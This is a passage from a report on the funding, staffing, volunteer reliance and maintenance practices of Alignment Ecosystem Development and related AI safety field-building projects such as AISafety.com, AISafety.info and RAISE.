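AED narrowly won this grant. The fund manager who led the investigation strongly supported it, but two others who examined it in detail doubted that it met the fund's standard. The managers put it to a vote, and it passed. Zhang and colleagues explain that the fund leans towards a grant when one manager is very excited and the others are more neutral, on the theory that individual enthusiasm is better than consensus at finding the occasional big success.

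The 2024 fundraising page shows $13,965 raised, just short of its next milestone, $15,000. At the rate of the earlier stipends, the amount raised would pay one person for a little over three months, too little to move several volunteers into full-time jobs. Alignment Ecosystem Development also sought money for the time of a designer, a content maker and a developer through a separate appeal, *AISafety.com Fundraiser*, which shows $0 raised. This may be partly because the team had said in the site's launch post, *AISafety.com*, that it did not accept donations.

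The next large grant came in 2025. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $91,000 in general support for AED, funded by Jaan Tallinn. This includes a $10,000 "speculation grant", which the fund had awarded before the round finished. In the same round, evaluators recommended two grants worth $244,000 for technical research and algorithm design at the Agent Foundations Field Network, a separate organisation that plex also counts among the results of those self-funded years.

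According to the draft *About us* page, AISafety.com runs on about $100,000 a year from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The money covers one full-time and one part-time salary, plus costs such as hosting. The draft doesn't identify the two people paid. The 2023 grant to AED covered the same amount of staff time, so the new money seems to have kept a small team going rather than enlarging it.

### Finding people to take charge

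More money might not have found owners for the projects on AED's board. Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work formerly called Open Philanthropy, also has trouble finding founders. In *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, a staff member wrote that most of the activities that would help had no significant project devoted to them, mainly because funders received few promising applications. Coefficient Giving was hiring recruiters to search for founders and persuade them to accept its money. If a funder that can offer salaries has to recruit founders this way, AED probably could not expect many to volunteer after reading a short description on a website.

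AISafety.info's *Volunteer* page instead emphasises a shortage of funding, which it gives as the reason for newcomers to volunteer for field-building, citing AISafety.com and AI Safety Quest as examples. A lack of funding and a lack of owners can both limit projects. AISafety.com and AI Safety Quest already had people in charge and could have used more paid time, while a proposal with no owner has nobody to spend the money.

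Vael Gates's AI Safety Field Building Hub is the closest comparison with a published result. The FTX Future Fund paid for it, and Gates meant to take on projects the community suggested and mentor new people. About six months after announcing it, Gates reported failing at both in *Retrospective on the AI Safety Field Building Hub*. The community seldom suggested anything Gates preferred to the work already planned. Gates was also busy and knew few people they would happily delegate a high-level project to. Gates matched one or two suggestions with people ready to carry them out.

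That is a very low number, but it may not be a good guide to what AED could expect. The Hub had funding and paid staff, and spent much of its effort interviewing and surveying AI researchers. Finding people to take on others' ideas was only part of its work, whereas AED held a monthly call for that purpose. Gates also found hiring, evaluating and training people stressful, and attributed many of the planned changes to personal fit. Someone who enjoyed that work might have made more matches.

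A project that does have an owner can depend on that person too heavily. Before AISafety.com became a resource hub, Elverlin ran a startup under the same name. It planned to use GPT-3, an early large language model, to automate office work for companies in exchange for data that might help alignment research. In *Retrospective lessons from the failed alignment startup* (Elverlin, 2023), he reports investing $55,000 of his own money and receiving $50,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund. He took no salary, and although the team had four people, he was doing a disproportionate share of the work, which he later thought should have been a warning.

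Little else from the startup applies to AED, because a free directory doesn't depend on paying customers. Elverlin closed the startup after 18 months because its main customer would not commit, Microsoft was planning competing products and the data looked unpromising. Still, the division of work on the later AISafety.com would have reduced the load on Elverlin. He may have arranged it that way because of the startup, but he doesn't seem to have said so publicly.

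AISafety.info found a way to make ownership less demanding. Its team planned a three-day writing event with Apart Research for June 2023. Participants could help with each other's articles, but the organisers encouraged them to put one person in charge of each (*Announcing AISafety.info's Write-a-thon*, StevenK, 2023). It is much easier to find someone to take responsibility for an article for a weekend than for a website indefinitely.

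### Keeping the content correct

Robertson wrote that useful lists of courses, funders and local groups generally become outdated, and that AED's own maintenance had until recently been "largely ad hoc". Before the team adopted the maintenance schedule, it made updates when it happened to hear of changes.

A directory needs regular work after its launch. Robertson's schedule called for the team to look for new events and programmes twice a week. Every two weeks, it would add newly announced dates, look for changed deadlines and check whether applications were open. The team would review most of the other lists every three months, like the project board. The jobs page updated automatically from the 80,000 Hours database.

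The schedule is a fairly strong argument for paid staff, though Robertson did not present it as one. The checks are repetitive, and missing a fortnight's checks could leave a closed programme listed on the site as open.

AISafety.info had started paying for content earlier. In February 2023, *AI Safety Info Distillation Fellowship* announced the first of the site's three-month fellowships, with up to five places. Volunteers had built the site's system in their free time, but the fellows would work full time for $2,500 a month, so a full group would cost $37,500. Rick Schwall of the funding organisation Saving Humanity from Homo Sapiens had approached the site's team and paid for the programme.

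Applicants had to start as volunteers. They joined Rob Miles's Discord, wrote or edited answers until 6 March, and gave feedback to other writers. The team planned to choose those who consistently did good work. The team could see how people worked before paying them, and applicants who weren't chosen would still have improved the site.

A second fellowship, from July to October 2023, had at least five places at the same rate of pay. The June writing event was the main way to get a place. The event also offered prizes of $1,000, $600, $300 and $100 for the best entries, and $200 for a serious entry chosen at random. The team still wanted volunteer editors and programmers alongside the paid fellows.

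Miles also received $121,575 from the Long-Term Future Fund for a year of outreach, including videos and work on AISafety.info. About $50,000 of it was for contractors and other expenses. Zhang and colleagues thought his YouTube channel was more successful than his other projects, though they said this was hard to assess. The manager who investigated the grant still considered the other projects significantly more valuable than the fund's marginal grants.

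### Working around irregular hours

Mateusz Bagiński, who had some software engineering skills, joined the AISafety.info team in September 2022. By his account, he put in several hours a week over the next year, "when I had time". Even with this limited time, he worked on the site's chatbot and moved its entire database of articles into Google Docs, which probably later allowed any reader to suggest a change to an article.

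AISafety.info published this testimonial on a page that encourages people to volunteer, so it is selected evidence, and volunteers who quit after a few weeks are unlikely to be featured there. It does show that irregular hours can suit some substantial jobs. A database migration, for example, can usually wait until the volunteer is free, unlike work tied to a course's application deadline.

RAISE, an earlier attempt to create an online course about AI safety, had far more trouble with its volunteers. More than 80 people signed up to write the content, but the organisers could not get most of them to turn up consistently, and gradually switched to paying people. According to *RAISE post-mortem*, funding covered only about one full-time worker on a fairly low wage and never lasted more than two months ahead, and the founder spent nearly all their time on overhead. Production rose sharply after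 RAISE moved to the EA Hotel, now called CEEALAR, and grew to about four full-time workers. RAISE closed in 2019, after about two years, when one funder declined to continue its support and another rejected an application.

The founder's first lesson was "Don't rely on volunteers", though they cautioned that this was one person's experience and that the result would depend on the task and the incentives. In November 2021, the founder added that a newer course, Cambridge's AGI Safety Fundamentals, looked likely to succeed. They believed this was mainly because its organisers used existing materials instead of writing their own.

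The later explanation makes RAISE weaker evidence against using volunteers in general. Its organisers had asked volunteers to produce an entire course, which would be hard in spare hours even if everyone turned up. AED's directories mostly link to other people's writing, so each volunteer has much less to do. AI Safety Careers and AISafety.info are closer to RAISE because someone has to write and revise the explanations. Miles had lectured for RAISE, so he had seen these difficulties before his own team began paying editors.

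AED does not seem to have published a retrospective of its own or any figures on how long its volunteers stay, and it is unclear how many of AISafety.com's volunteers were active at once. The public data therefore don't show whether AED retained its volunteers better than RAISE did.

### Concentrating on fewer projects

Some managers at the Long-Term Future Fund worried that AED was taking on too many projects instead of focusing on one. By their count, it had built, taken over, maintained or closely partnered with about 15. They also questioned the quality of the results, and feared that newcomers who first encountered AI safety through AED's work might come away unimpressed with the whole field.

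Oliver Habryka, another of the fund's managers, was excited about the grant even though no single project particularly impressed him. He had heard of many people benefiting from AED's support, and believed that good infrastructure work often consists of scattered help that is hard to document, such as plex's moderation of Rob Miles's Discord. If he is right, AED did more than a list of its finished websites would show, and cutting projects could also cut some of this informal help.

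AED has since moved some way towards the critics' position. Its general donation page lists four "current key projects": AISafety.com, AISafety.info, the agent foundations course and the list of reserved web addresses. AISafety.com has also absorbed several of the older directories. AED has not publicly connected these changes with the fund managers' criticism, and may have made them simply because one site is easier to keep current than five. Gates also decided on a narrower organisation, with a smaller team and no public suggestions. AED kept its public board but had paused the monthly calls by March 2026.

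AISafety.com still advertises for volunteers on that board. In its entry in *Volunteer projects*, it asks for help with user research and testing, promotion, search-engine ranking, and programming other than visual styling. Much of this work consists of tasks that a volunteer can finish before leaving, such as interviewing five users or fixing a faulty filter. The lists will stay current after the volunteer leaves, as long as the core team keeps to its schedule.
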